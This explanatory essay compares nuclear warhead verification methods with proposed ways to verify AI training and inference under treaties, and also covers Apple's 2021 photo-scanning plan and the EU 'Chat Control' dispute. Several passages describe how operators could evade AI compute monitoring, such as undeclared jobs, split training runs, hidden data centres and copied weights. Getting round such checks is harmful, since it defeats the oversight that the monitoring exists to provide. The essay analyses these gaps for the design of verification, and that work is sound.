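Suppose the beam has 1,000 units at one of these energies and the peak measures 30. The warhead might let through 60 per cent and the foil send 5 per cent of that to the detector, or the warhead might let through 75 per cent and the foil send 4 per cent. The inspector can't tell which pair is correct. But if it is the first, and a fake with none of the isotope replaces the warhead, the same foil gives a peak of 50. The inspector needs only to compare the peaks from the two items. Measuring from several angles can also catch a fake that has the right isotopes in the wrong shape.

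*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) reports a test of the central measurement at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The stand-in warhead was a plate of depleted uranium about 3 millimetres thick between two layers of plastic. In the fakes, lead replaced some or all of the uranium and matched its weight per unit of area to within 1 per cent, so an ordinary X-ray image would probably have missed the swap.

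They set the alarm at a difference of three sigma from the genuine item. A fake made entirely with lead differed by 7.9 sigma, and by 9.8 on a second measurement. They also built a second stand-in with twice as much uranium. Its all-lead fake differed by 10.7 sigma, and a fake with half the uranium replaced differed by 4.6. A repeat measurement of the first genuine item differed by 1.7 sigma, mostly because the beam had changed slightly overnight. Measuring each item took about an hour. Swapping one kind of plutonium for another would be the harder test. In simulations that Danagoulian presented, replacing weapon-grade plutonium with fuel-grade plutonium produced a difference of 14.6 sigma.

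Real warheads are much thicker than these plates, and the isotopes that matter most give weaker signals, so the MIT equipment would need impractically long measurements. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million could check a uranium weapon in 15 to 20 minutes per viewing angle. They conclude that such a facility could verify realistic designs in under an hour, but they estimate about five hours for the hardest plutonium case.

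They also acknowledge that the method is not strictly zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees a spectrum rather than a flat result. With several peaks from one isotope, the inspector might have enough equations to solve for the secret thickness. To prevent this, the inspected party could put extra plates of the same materials in the beam. The inspector could then calculate only the combined thickness of warhead and plates, which is an upper limit on the warhead's thickness. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, which describes a related MIT experiment, uses neutrons instead of X-rays and relies on the same kind of limit. The paper suggests that one or two kilograms of weapon plutonium in the filter would make the limit too loose to be useful to a spy.

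### What still needs guarding

The phrase "never measured" in the 2014 paper is correct for the inspection itself, but the inspected party must measure its own warhead beforehand to calculate the preloads. Anyone who sees a preload can subtract it from the expected total to recover the secret picture. The foil must also stay secret unless the inspected party adds extra plates. Marleau, of Sandia National Laboratories, therefore says both methods still contain an information barrier, made of physical parts instead of electronics.

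Sandia specialists had already examined the 2014 protocol in detail. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues point out that any result that isn't flat reveals part of the preload, even if the cause is an honest mistake rather than cheating. If the neutron generator failed to start, the detectors would show the entire preload. If the warhead were slightly out of place, its edges would appear in the totals. An error too small to notice in one inspection could become visible after many. In cryptography, a failed attempt does little harm and the parties try again, but a single failure in a warhead inspection could reveal a design secret.

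An earlier version of the protocol was less exposed to this. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed loading two detector arrays with the same random numbers, one for the reference and one for the item under inspection. The inspector would check that nine out of ten pairs matched, then use the tenth. An array that received no neutrons would show only random numbers. But the scheme needed detectors that kept only a few digits of each count, and such detectors were hypothetical.

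Like any template test, the protocol depends on a genuine reference warhead, but the Sandia specialists point out that it makes this requirement harder to meet. Later inspections can usually use a stored template instead of the reference item, but the 2014 protocol needs the warhead itself each time, so guards would have to watch it for years. The specialists still see value in letting the inspector choose at the last minute which equipment to use on which item, and this would work with other kinds of detector.

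Sandia's own design needs no preload. Two items stand on opposite sides of a detector surrounded by a rotating mask. Wherever one half of the mask has an opening, the other half is solid, so the detector measures exactly those parts of one item that are blocked on the other. As the mask turns, the total signal stays constant if the items are identical and changes if they differ.

Researchers have tried this with plutonium oxide at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. In a later demonstration, they moved two radioactive sources in circles to imitate rings whose radii were either equal or 2 centimetres apart. Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, report that over twenty trials the alarms for different items occurred about as often as their model predicted. The procedure still includes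 a very small information barrier, which hides the count from the inspectors. If the detector is large compared with the shadow of each piece of the mask, the count fluctuates slightly as the mask turns, and Marleau warns that records of many measurements could reveal some design information.

### Passports for warheads

All these methods compare items brought to an inspection. A treaty would also require tracking warheads between inspections, as they move between bases and workshops. Perry (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, describes a system that does this with mathematical proofs about records. It gives each warhead a "passport", a secret history with an entry for every move, repair or other event.

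When something happens to a warhead, its owner adds an entry and sends the other country a commitment to the entry, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the change from the previous entry follows the treaty's rules. For example, the proof can show that the warhead went to a permitted place and that the journey took a reasonable time. The other country can check the proof without learning where the warhead is. It also can't tell which commitments belong to the same warhead, so it doesn't learn how many warheads there are.

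Each entry also contains the commitment to the previous entry, so changing an old entry would break the chain. To make each commitment, the system calculates a fingerprint of every field, such as the location, and combines the fingerprints in pairs until one remains. This lets the owner reveal a single field later and prove that it belonged to the original entry. Neither country has to trust the other's cryptography, because the system calculates every fingerprint with both an American and a Russian method, and a forger would have to defeat both.

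At agreed intervals, each country can ask the other to open some fields. In one of Perry's examples, Russia asks about an American entry and learns that it records maintenance in Texas. The answer also reveals the link to the previous entry, and the treaty's rules let Russia infer that the warhead was already in Texas and inactive. These challenges build confidence, but they release facts beyond "pass" or "fail", and one fact can expose others.

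The rules also allow for accidents. If a blizzard delays a train beyond the permitted travel time, the owner can't produce the normal proof. Instead, the owner proves that it has marked the entry as an exception and reveals its explanation. The other side can accept the explanation or take it to a joint commission.

In tests on one rented computer, preparing and producing a proof took about 37 minutes, while checking it took less than 25 milliseconds. A treaty with 10,000 updates a day would need about 260 such computers running continuously, which a nuclear-weapon state could afford. Newer types of fingerprint designed for these proofs would need much less computing.

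Perry's proofs cannot show that the entries are true. The system takes its data from the databases the United States and Russia already use to manage their warheads. Perry argues that keeping a second, false set of records would be risky, because a country could lose track of real weapons and foreign intelligence might notice the contradictions. This argument is reasonable against falsifying thousands of entries, but weaker against leaving out a few warheads. A warhead without a passport produces no commitments, and every proof about the others remains valid.

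*Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* (Pomper, Moon and colleagues, 2024), the policy study behind the system, accounts for this by combining the passports with sensors on the equipment that handles warheads and inspections of suspicious sites. Its cheating scenarios include building undeclared warheads and moving them through the monitored system alongside declared ones.

### Proving what an AI model did

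The same kind of mathematics can prove that an AI model performed a particular calculation. The operator proves a statement of the form

"I know a w for which C(x, w) = y"

C is a calculation known to both sides, x and y are the inputs and outputs that the inspector may see, and w is everything that stays secret. For a chatbot, w could contain the model's weights, the user's request and the answer, and x could contain only commitments to them. C would run the model and check that all three matched their commitments. A valid proof would show that the model with the committed weights turned the committed request into the committed answer, without revealing the weights, request or answer to the inspector.

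This would remove two problems with the chip-based and network-based designs. The inspector's computers would never handle the secret records, so they couldn't leak them. It also wouldn't matter who made the chip that produced the proof, because a tampered chip can't produce a valid proof of a false statement without an infeasible amount of computation. But some proof systems, including the one Perry uses, need a set of starting numbers that both sides trust. Anyone who secretly kept the random values used to create those numbers could forge proofs, so rivals would have to generate the starting numbers together.

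The inspector has to know the calculation. In the usual systems, that means publishing the model's architecture, such as the number and arrangement of its layers, which a company may regard as a trade secret. Some researchers have found a way to hide the architecture and reveal only the model's approximate size, but they did this for convolutional networks, which mostly process images, not for language models.

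Such a proof, like an exact rerun, doesn't show that the answer was allowed. Checking a rule against helping with fraud would require a second calculation to judge the text, perhaps by another AI model, and the proof would reproduce that model's mistakes. The operator would also need to know the test to produce the proof, and could look for ways around it, whereas an audit room can keep the inspector's test secret.

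### The price of a proof

Cost is the main obstacle. zkLLM, a proof system for language models published in 2024, needed about 803 seconds on one AI chip to prove a single pass of Llama 2 13B through a text. That model has 13 billion weights and was already small by the standards of the time. One chip can therefore produce

86,400 seconds a day / 803 ≈ 108 proofs a day

The data centre in Cankaya's example answers 17 billion requests a day with 200,000 chips. Proving every answer at this speed would take nearly 160 million chips, so the inspector would have to pick requests at random. By the 3/n rule for random samples, clean results would support these limits with 95 per cent confidence:

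| Chips making proofs | Share of the 200,000 chips | Proofs a day | Share of violations ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005% | 108 | Above 2.8% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 1,080 | Above 0.28% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 10,800 | Above 0.028% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 108,000 | Above 0.0028% |

A hundred chips is a small fraction of the total at a site this size, but proofs are no better than other random checks at catching rare misuse.

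In zkLLM's tests, the time for a proof grew roughly with the square root of the model's size. If that continued, a model a hundred times larger would take ten times as long, and 100 chips could rule out only violations above about 0.28 per cent. The trend comes from small models, however, and may not hold this far. If the time grew in proportion to size instead, the limit would be about 2.8 per cent.

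The speed figure is also more than two years old, and a system ten times faster would reach the same limits with a tenth of the chips. These figures cover only answers to requests. A training run involves far more computation, including all the adjustments to the weights, and zkLLM's speed doesn't show how much computing it would take to prove even a sample of that.

### Jobs without a proof

Faster proofs would not solve the problem of undeclared work. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 jobs, declares 990 and proves that those 990 followed the rules. All the proofs can be valid while the other ten jobs train a forbidden model. Those ten have no commitments, so a random sample can never include them. A country could evade verification in the same way by keeping a few warheads without passports.

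A proof alone cannot show that the list is complete, because it can only connect numbers that somebody has already recorded. The operator could prove, for example, that the declared jobs add up to the total on a chip's operation counter, but the inspector would then have to trust the counter and know that no other chips existed. If proofs replaced the audit room, inspectors would still need the network taps, the guards around them and some way to find undeclared data centres.

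## Apple's 2021 plan to scan photos for known abuse images

Apple designed a match-only system for checking private individuals, whereas the nuclear barriers and the AI proposals modelled on them are meant for checking states and large organisations. Apple announced the plan on 5 August 2021, according to New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021). The company wanted to find known images of child sexual abuse in iCloud Photos, its online photo storage, without learning anything about users' other pictures. Critics mostly feared what governments would do with the system.

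Other companies already searched for known abuse images, but mostly on their own servers. Apple planned to run part of the search on the user's phone, an approach called client-side scanning.

### From the photo to the report

The search relied on a list of image fingerprints. Apple's program, NeuralHash, was meant to give a picture the same fingerprint even after it was resized, cropped or re-encoded, unlike the fingerprints used in commitments, which change completely if a single bit of the record changes. Child safety organisations would supply the fingerprints of abuse images they had already identified. Apple could not check those images itself, because the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the only non-governmental organisation that American law allows to hold them.

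Apple (2021) described the process in *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features*. Every phone would carry the list in "blinded" form, encrypted so that the owner couldn't read it. When the owner uploaded a photo to iCloud, the phone would calculate the photo's fingerprint and compare it with the blinded list, but could not determine whether there was a match. It would put the encrypted result in a "safety voucher", along with a version of the picture such as a low-resolution copy, and upload the voucher with the photo.

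Apple's servers could open the matching vouchers only after an account passed a threshold, which Apple expected to set at 30 matches. Each matching voucher would hold one share of a decryption key, and the shares would be useless until the servers had enough of them. The phone would also send dummy vouchers so that Apple couldn't count an account's matches below the threshold.

Once an account's matches exceeded the threshold, Apple's servers could access low-resolution copies of the matching pictures but no information about the others. A second fingerprint program would check the copies, and then an Apple employee would look at them. If they showed abuse, Apple would disable the account and report it to NCMEC, which works with the police. For almost everyone, the system would release nothing. But a "fail" would let Apple's staff see private pictures, whereas in Cankaya's audit room only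 computers would examine the record.

### One in a trillion

Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million photos that did not show abuse and found three false matches. A separate test on about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults found none. Apple assumed a false-match rate of one in a million when it chose the threshold. It described this as a safety margin of two orders of magnitude, although one in a million is only about 33 times the measured rate. It claimed the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion.

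The arithmetic supports that claim. If a library has N photos and each has a chance p of matching falsely, the expected number of false matches is λ = N × p. The chance of getting exactly 30 is about

e^(−λ) × λ^30 / 30!

For a library of a million photos, λ is 1 and the chance is about 10^−33. The chance reaches one in a trillion only at around 6 million photos.

This calculation treats false matches as unrelated accidents, but people can also create them deliberately. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021) reports that researchers soon recovered a pre-release version of NeuralHash from Apple's phone software. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous people had made harmless-looking pictures that produced false matches. Apple's second fingerprint program, which it would keep secret on its servers, was meant to catch such pictures, and human reviewers could reject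 any that got through. The attack would therefore probably not have brought an innocent user to the attention of the police, but the one-in-a-trillion figure did not cover it.

### Whoever controls the list

Abelson and colleagues, 14 specialists in cryptography and computer security, raised a more basic objection that better matching could not fix. Apple stressed that NeuralHash contained no information about abuse images and only tested whether two pictures were really the same. It would therefore search for any picture whose fingerprint somebody put on the list. A government looking for dissidents might only need to add pictures of a protest or a religious leader, and the phones would run the same program and send the same kind of voucher.

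Limiting a system's output therefore does not limit what it can search for. Suppose a system releases one bit about each account, "match" or "no match". A match points to a serious crime if the list contains abuse images, but it could point to a political opponent if the list contains a photo of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Reinhardt and colleagues' measure of leakage for warheads counts bits, so it could give the system the same score with either list. Anyone who can keep changing the question can also learn much more than one bit, since ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 (2^10) possibilities.

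Users could not have checked the list for such additions, because the fingerprints were encrypted and the original images were illegal to possess. Abelson and colleagues warn that even a child safety organisation might miss an addition, because somebody could alter a real abuse image so that its fingerprint also matched an unrelated political picture.

They had reasons to expect pressure. The European Union was already interested in scanning for terrorism and organised crime as well as child abuse. The EU, Britain and Australia also had laws that could make companies redirect existing scanners to new targets. In 2009 China had required a program called Green Dam on all new personal computers. It was advertised as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities.

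Green Dam shows that software with an accepted purpose can hide a search for political content. It is weaker evidence that governments would have taken over Apple's system, because the Chinese government had itself ordered Green Dam's installation. Abelson and colleagues base their case mainly on how easily somebody could change the list and how hard it would be for users to notice.

### Apple's replies

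Apple's review accepted that an organisation might supply the wrong fingerprints, either by mistake or under coercion. Its main safeguard was to use only fingerprints that at least two organisations under different governments had supplied independently. If A and B are their lists, the phone would receive

L = A ∩ B

which contains only the entries that appear in both. One government could not add a picture by putting pressure on its own organisation alone. ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* reports that Apple had first planned to rely on NCMEC's list and changed this after criticism. It also made the threshold of 30 public at that point.

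Every iPhone would get the same list as part of its operating system, with no separate updates. A government could not quietly send a special list to one person, and any addition it obtained would affect Apple's customers everywhere. Apple would also commit to the list by publishing a fingerprint of the entire encrypted version, which users could compare with the fingerprint on their phones. Outside auditors could visit Apple and confirm that it had combined the organisations' lists correctly, without seeing any of the images.

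The human reviewers were another safeguard, probably the best one, because they would check whether a picture showed abuse, not just whether it matched the list. If a government planted a picture of a protest in the list, nobody would be reported for having it unless the government also forced the reviewers to cooperate. Apple promised to refuse any request to add other images to the list or to report users for anything else.

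Abelson and colleagues reply that these protections depended on Apple's ability and willingness to enforce its own policy. Apple had already moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a Chinese state-owned company. It had also removed from its Russian app store a voting app linked to the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Two governments could also work together, and Abelson and colleagues ask whether Apple would accept a joint list from Russia and Belarus. Apple could also lower the threshold, although it promised in its review to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion.

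An outside auditor could confirm that Apple had copied the organisations' lists accurately, but would still have to trust that the original images showed abuse. Attestation leaves a similar gap in AI monitoring, because it can confirm that a chip is running particular software even if that software's rule is unacceptable.

Apple's safeguards would have worked fairly well against a single government that interfered in secret, but much less well against one that openly passed a law. Abelson and colleagues expect companies to comply eventually with the demands of countries where they have large sales or employ staff.

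### Pause and withdrawal

By 4 September 2021, Apple had postponed the launch, according to *A (late) Layman’s Overview of the Technology Behind Apple’s CSAM Detection*. Abelson and colleagues praised the company for publishing its design and for delaying after the attacks on NeuralHash. A list of earlier posts in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) dates the plan's abandonment to December 2022.

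Apple explained its reasons more fully in August 2023, in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a child safety group that wanted it to resume scanning. Apple wrote that scanning everyone's stored data would give thieves new ways to steal it. It also warned that searching for one kind of content could lead to mass surveillance and to demands for searches of encrypted messages. By then Apple had accepted much of the objection it had tried to answer in 2021 with audits and a promise to refuse demands for wider scanning.

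### The European dispute over message scanning

The argument continued in the European Union, where it was mainly about messages. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law, widely known as "Chat Control", that would require online platforms to detect, report and remove child sexual abuse material. The proposal covered encrypted messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community. In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the explicit duty to scan all private messages. Critics quoted by Tsai said the new text would still pressure companies to scan "voluntarily".

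Companies had been scanning unencrypted messages under an EU privacy exemption that lapsed in April 2026 (Rhein-Zeitung, *EU einig bei «Chatkontrolle»*, 2026). In July the EU adopted a temporary replacement that runs until 3 April 2028. It does not cover end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) lists Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo as the companies that scan voluntarily.

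Much of the dispute over permanent rules is about what the scanners may look for. According to a German diplomatic cable from November 2026, cited in the anoni.net summary, at least nine governments wanted companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming, in which adults approach children online to abuse them. Other governments would leave out grooming, and some would allow only known images. Parliament wanted searches to cover only known material and specific users, with a judge's prior approval.

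These differences would change the scanner's rule far more than its output. A search for known images needs only a list of them, as in Apple's plan. To find new images or grooming, a program has to judge what a picture shows or what a conversation means. Either scanner could report a simple "match", but the second would examine much more of people's lives and make different mistakes.

Supporters of broader scanning point to abuse that companies currently miss. Spain's representative said Spanish civil society groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that maintains lists of known images, considers matching against such lists effective and protective of privacy. But by 1 December, 594 researchers had signed an open letter that called such matching "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed". According to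 The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026), the researchers agree with Parliament that scanning should cover only suspects whom a judicial authority has identified.

Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent rules. Then Ireland, which held the Council presidency, proposed removing the express protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could let companies scan messages on people's devices before encryption, Reuter reports. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the Council was also apparently considering bypassing Parliament's negotiating team. The next negotiating session was due on 8 December 2026.

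Abelson and colleagues most feared that governments would secretly expand a scanner's targets. The European dispute, by contrast, is partly public, and Parliament can refuse to agree. But it shows that governments may want broader searches than an image list allows, and may reopen a privacy protection late in the negotiations.

### Who may change the test

Both sides knew AVNG's three attributes and thresholds, and nobody could rewrite the chips that held its programs. An iPhone user could not have read Apple's list or negotiated over its contents, and the next operating system update could have changed the list. People whose work runs in a data centre would be in a similar position, so AI monitoring would need safeguards on rule changes as well as limits on its output.

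Apple's plan is weaker evidence about how a treaty would work. Apple never launched the system, so nobody knows which additions governments would have demanded or whether Apple would have refused them as it had promised. Apple would also have had a commercial reason to comply, because it wanted to keep selling phones in each country. Under a treaty, a rival government would have a say in the test. Its inspectors would have little reason to help the host government find dissidents and could refuse to approve such a search, although they might agree to it in exchange for something they wanted more.

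A treaty could also publish many of its rules, such as a limit of 10^25 operations, whereas a list of abuse images has to stay secret. But some AI proposals would let inspectors keep their test questions secret. Users would then have to trust a test they could not read, as Apple's customers would have had to.

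## How inspecting a data centre differs from inspecting a warhead

A test that nobody can change, like AVNG's, suits plutonium because a container with 2 kilograms of it today will still have almost exactly that much in twenty years. AI changes much faster, and other differences between AI and warheads also affect how useful the nuclear design is.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed agreements that stop countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, limit American and Russian arsenals, or ban nuclear tests. For each kind of agreement, the strongest widely used inspection system had no known major failure. Baker argued that monitoring large training runs through their chips could become about as manageable as verifying these nuclear agreements. Researchers would first have to develop affordable inspection methods that protect secrets, and governments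 would have to set up a modest system that they could quickly strengthen.

This record is weak evidence about information barriers because no treaty relied on one. Inspectors counted missiles, kept accounts of nuclear material and used sensors to detect explosions. Baker's cases therefore support counting chips much better than checking secret workloads. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, an article with James McKeon, Panda (2026) points out that AI researchers often mix two traditions of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that civilian programmes stay civilian, while arms control treaties let states check one another's weapons. An AI agreement might need both, since counting every chip in a country resembles the IAEA's work, and checking a rival's training run resembles arms control.

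### No radiation to measure

A warhead emits radiation that inspectors can use as evidence of what it is. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors measured neutrons to tell one type of missile from another. Trained experts on either side could check such a measurement against an objective standard.

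A forbidden computation leaves no physical trace comparable to a warhead's radiation. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts data centres with nuclear plants, where inspectors can measure how far the operator has enriched the uranium. The same chips could train a medical model and a hacking tool on the same day. An information barrier for warheads can use radiation that escapes from a closed container, but one for data centres usually has to take in records of the computation itself. It therefore handles far more secret information to answer a similar question.

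The National Institute for Public Policy in the United States (NIPP, 2026) takes the objection further, calling it a category error to count and cap AI like a class of weapons, because AI is a general-purpose technology and states are competing over inputs such as computing power, factories, talent and energy. That is a good argument against treating models like warheads, but computing power is one of the inputs NIPP lists, and inspectors can count chips. The lack of a physical trace is a serious problem for rules about what people do with chips, but only a minor one for rules about the chips themselves.

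### Which rules fit a pass-or-fail test

Baker and colleagues translated possible AI rules into properties of models, data and code that an inspector might measure. The table includes several of their examples and sorts the rules by how well a machine could check them while reporting only "pass" or "fail".

| Rule | What the machine would check | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| A site may hold at most 50,000 AI chips | A count against a limit | Good |
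| No training run may exceed 10^25 operations | A total against a limit | Good, once the parties agree what counts as one run |
| Data centres may run only listed models | A fingerprint against a list | Good, but every updated model needs a new entry |
| Developers must test large models for dangerous abilities | Whether the agreed test ran, and the score | Partial, because the test may miss an ability |
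| Services must filter dangerous requests | Whether the filter is running | Partial, because a filter can run and still work badly |
| A developer must share its best model | The shared model's score against those of its other models | Poor, because the developer could hide a better one |
| No large model may specialise in military work | Training data, for material about weapons | Poor, because such data can have civilian uses |
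| Nobody may use AI for fraud or covert influence | The meaning of conversations | Poor, because honest judges may disagree |

Limits on chips and computation work like AVNG's mass test, but the parties would need to define them carefully. A developer could stop a run at 9 × 10^24 operations, save the model and continue a week later under another name. The software would therefore have to add up all the computation in a model's history, which requires a commitment to the weights at the start and end of each job.

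An approved-model list works more like a template. Experts judge a model once, and afterwards the machine only has to recognise it. Digital fingerprints match exactly, so the parties don't have to allow for small differences in manufacture as they do with warheads. But if the experts approved a model without noticing a dangerous ability, every later check would pass it, just as a fake "golden warhead" would let later fakes pass.

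A correct measurement also doesn't show that the rule achieves its purpose. Ansari lists four known ways around a limit on training computation. A developer can improve an existing model with a small amount of extra training, transfer abilities from a larger model to a new one, enlarge a model after its initial training, or let the finished model compute for longer before it answers. The machine could count every operation in the monitored run correctly and still pass a model that the limit was meant to prevent.

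There is also little agreement on the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI. Four of them set a maximum for a training run, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a factor of 1,000. By comparison, the American and Russian mass thresholds for plutonium, 500 grams and 2 kilograms, differed by a factor of four.

Any computation limit the parties choose will also go out of date. Suppose that better training methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A limit of 10^25 operations would have to fall to about 3 × 10^23 after five years to keep covering that ability. According to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari), AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, while chemical weapons inspectors still largely use the procedures of 1997. AVNG was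 demonstrated in Sarov about 13 years after the Trilateral Initiative began. An AI barrier could not take that long every time the rule changed.

Changing a limit inside a program that both sides have already examined should be fairly quick, but replacing a program that judges what a conversation means would require new certification and authentication. Rapid change is therefore a much bigger problem for rules about purpose and capability than for rules with a simple threshold.

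### Testing a share of the work

The American system at Los Alamos took about an hour to test one item. At that speed, a few machines could check a stock of several thousand warheads one by one. In a data centre that answers billions of requests a day, inspectors can check only a sample, so a "pass" applies to the site's work as a whole, not to any particular job.

This matters less for large training runs than it might seem, because the inspector can sample by size. Instead of picking random jobs, the inspector could pick a random chip and a random hour and ask what that chip was doing. Consider again a data centre with 10,000 chips that could together perform 3.2 × 10^26 operations in a year. A run of 10^25 operations would use about 3.1 per cent of that capacity. With 100 random checks, the chance of hitting the run at least once would be

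1 − (1 − 0.031)^100 ≈ 96 per cent

For a run of 10^24 operations, the chance of detection would fall to 27 per cent, and the inspector would need almost 1,000 checks to raise it back to about 95 per cent. These figures assume that the chips were busy all year, that they all kept accurate records and that the audit software would detect the forbidden run. Like random checks of requests, this method would almost certainly miss rare misuse.

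Frequent answers also give the inspector more to analyse. In the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns that a series of compliance reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. An inspector could combine the reports with satellite images, power use, job advertisements and publications. Better AI could later extract more from the same reports, so neither side can fully assess how much they will reveal when it signs the agreement.

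### What happens when the secret can be copied

According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Removing a missile required a vehicle big enough to carry it. By contrast, someone could copy a one-terabyte model out of a data centre in 80 seconds over a connection that carries 100 billion bits a second, leaving the original in place.

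Nuclear inspectors rely on the fact that material can't be in two places at once. The IAEA requires facilities to list all their nuclear material and report any changes. In its simplest form, the check is

missing = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The same sum works well for chips. Suppose a data centre starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and ships out 500. It should have 11,500, so if inspectors find 11,460, 40 are missing. Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because inspectors can count them exactly, whereas every measurement of plutonium has some error. But the sum is useless for model weights, because making a secret copy doesn't reduce the stock.

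*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries' nuclear programmes. The counterpart of the nuclear material list would be a confidential inventory of all the hardware in a data centre. Krawec rates its feasibility as low, mainly because no international body has the power to demand one. Krawec rates a public database of news, research papers and company announcements as the most feasible because researchers could build it without anyone's permission.

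Krawec attributes much of the IAEA's success to comparing what states declare, what inspectors find and what the agency learns from other sources. An information barrier could supply only part of what inspectors find. For example, a site might pass every check on its declared work while shipping records showed that it had received far more chips than it declared.

Copying also makes late detection much less useful. If inspectors discover that plutonium is missing, the state may still need time to make a weapon from it, but if they discover a forbidden model after its developer has copied it, they can't undo the copying. Daley therefore wants checks during training and a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious results.

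A copied model still needs chips to run, so limits on chips could restrict how widely anyone used it. However, Baker and colleagues caution that a powerful model may be dangerous even when few people use it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, notes that releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine hardware controls.

Models can be copied, and this difference weakens rules about possessing them more than any other. Inspectors can follow a warhead until its core is in a monitored store. They could watch an operator delete a model, but no information barrier could show that it was the last copy.

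### Sites that nobody declared

Both kinds of inspection depend on inspectors knowing about every relevant site, and an information barrier cannot ensure that they do. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared facilities while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to them. Baker reports that the programme came to light only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq. The inspection system had focused on declared sites, partly because its negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report any others.

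Governments responded with an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, and many countries have since accepted it. Even with this access, the IAEA often takes a long time to rule out secret activity. According to its report for 2021, it was still evaluating 60 of the 132 countries that had accepted both agreements.

Finding a secret data centre would be harder in some ways than finding a secret uranium enrichment plant, because enrichment scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can detect some distance away, and chips leave nothing comparable. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore looked at what satellites could detect. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. At a tenth of that power, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred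 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

How much this matters depends on the limit. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to complete a forbidden run, assuming each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second but runs at half that speed.

| Hidden chips | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 230 days | 6 years | 630 years |
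| 1,000 | 23 days | 230 days | 63 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 2.3 days | 230 days |

If satellites can find sites with 10,000 chips or more, they offer good protection for a limit of 10^27 but almost none for a limit of 10^24. Scher and colleagues, who propose the lower limit, would also monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which is about 1/600 of the size that satellites can reliably find.

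The figure of 10,000 chips comes from a single analysis of public images. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the analysis assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines one possible hiding place, which, according to the paper, nobody had seriously investigated before.

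Ownership records would help. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for. New chips would be easier to follow because, as Baker points out, chip production is much more concentrated than uranium production. Existing chips would gradually become less useful.

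Nuclear verification shares this weakness, so it isn't a reason to reject information barriers for AI. The weakness may matter more for AI, though, because a country with thousands of warheads might gain little by hiding five more, whereas a single hidden data centre could train a model as capable as any trained at a declared site.

### Who may investigate a "fail"

When a warhead information barrier shows a red light, inspectors have little to investigate, and some faults in the American prototypes appeared only in secure mode. A data centre's records would still exist after a failed check, but experts could examine them only if the agreement gave someone that right.

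On paper, the IAEA can supplement its scheduled routine inspections with a special inspection when its information is insufficient (*The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026). In practice, Baker found, governments expect it to have credible evidence of a violation first, so special inspections are rare. The agency did not carry one out in Syria after Israel bombed a building that news reports suggested had held a nuclear reactor. An ambiguous "fail" would seldom meet that standard of evidence.

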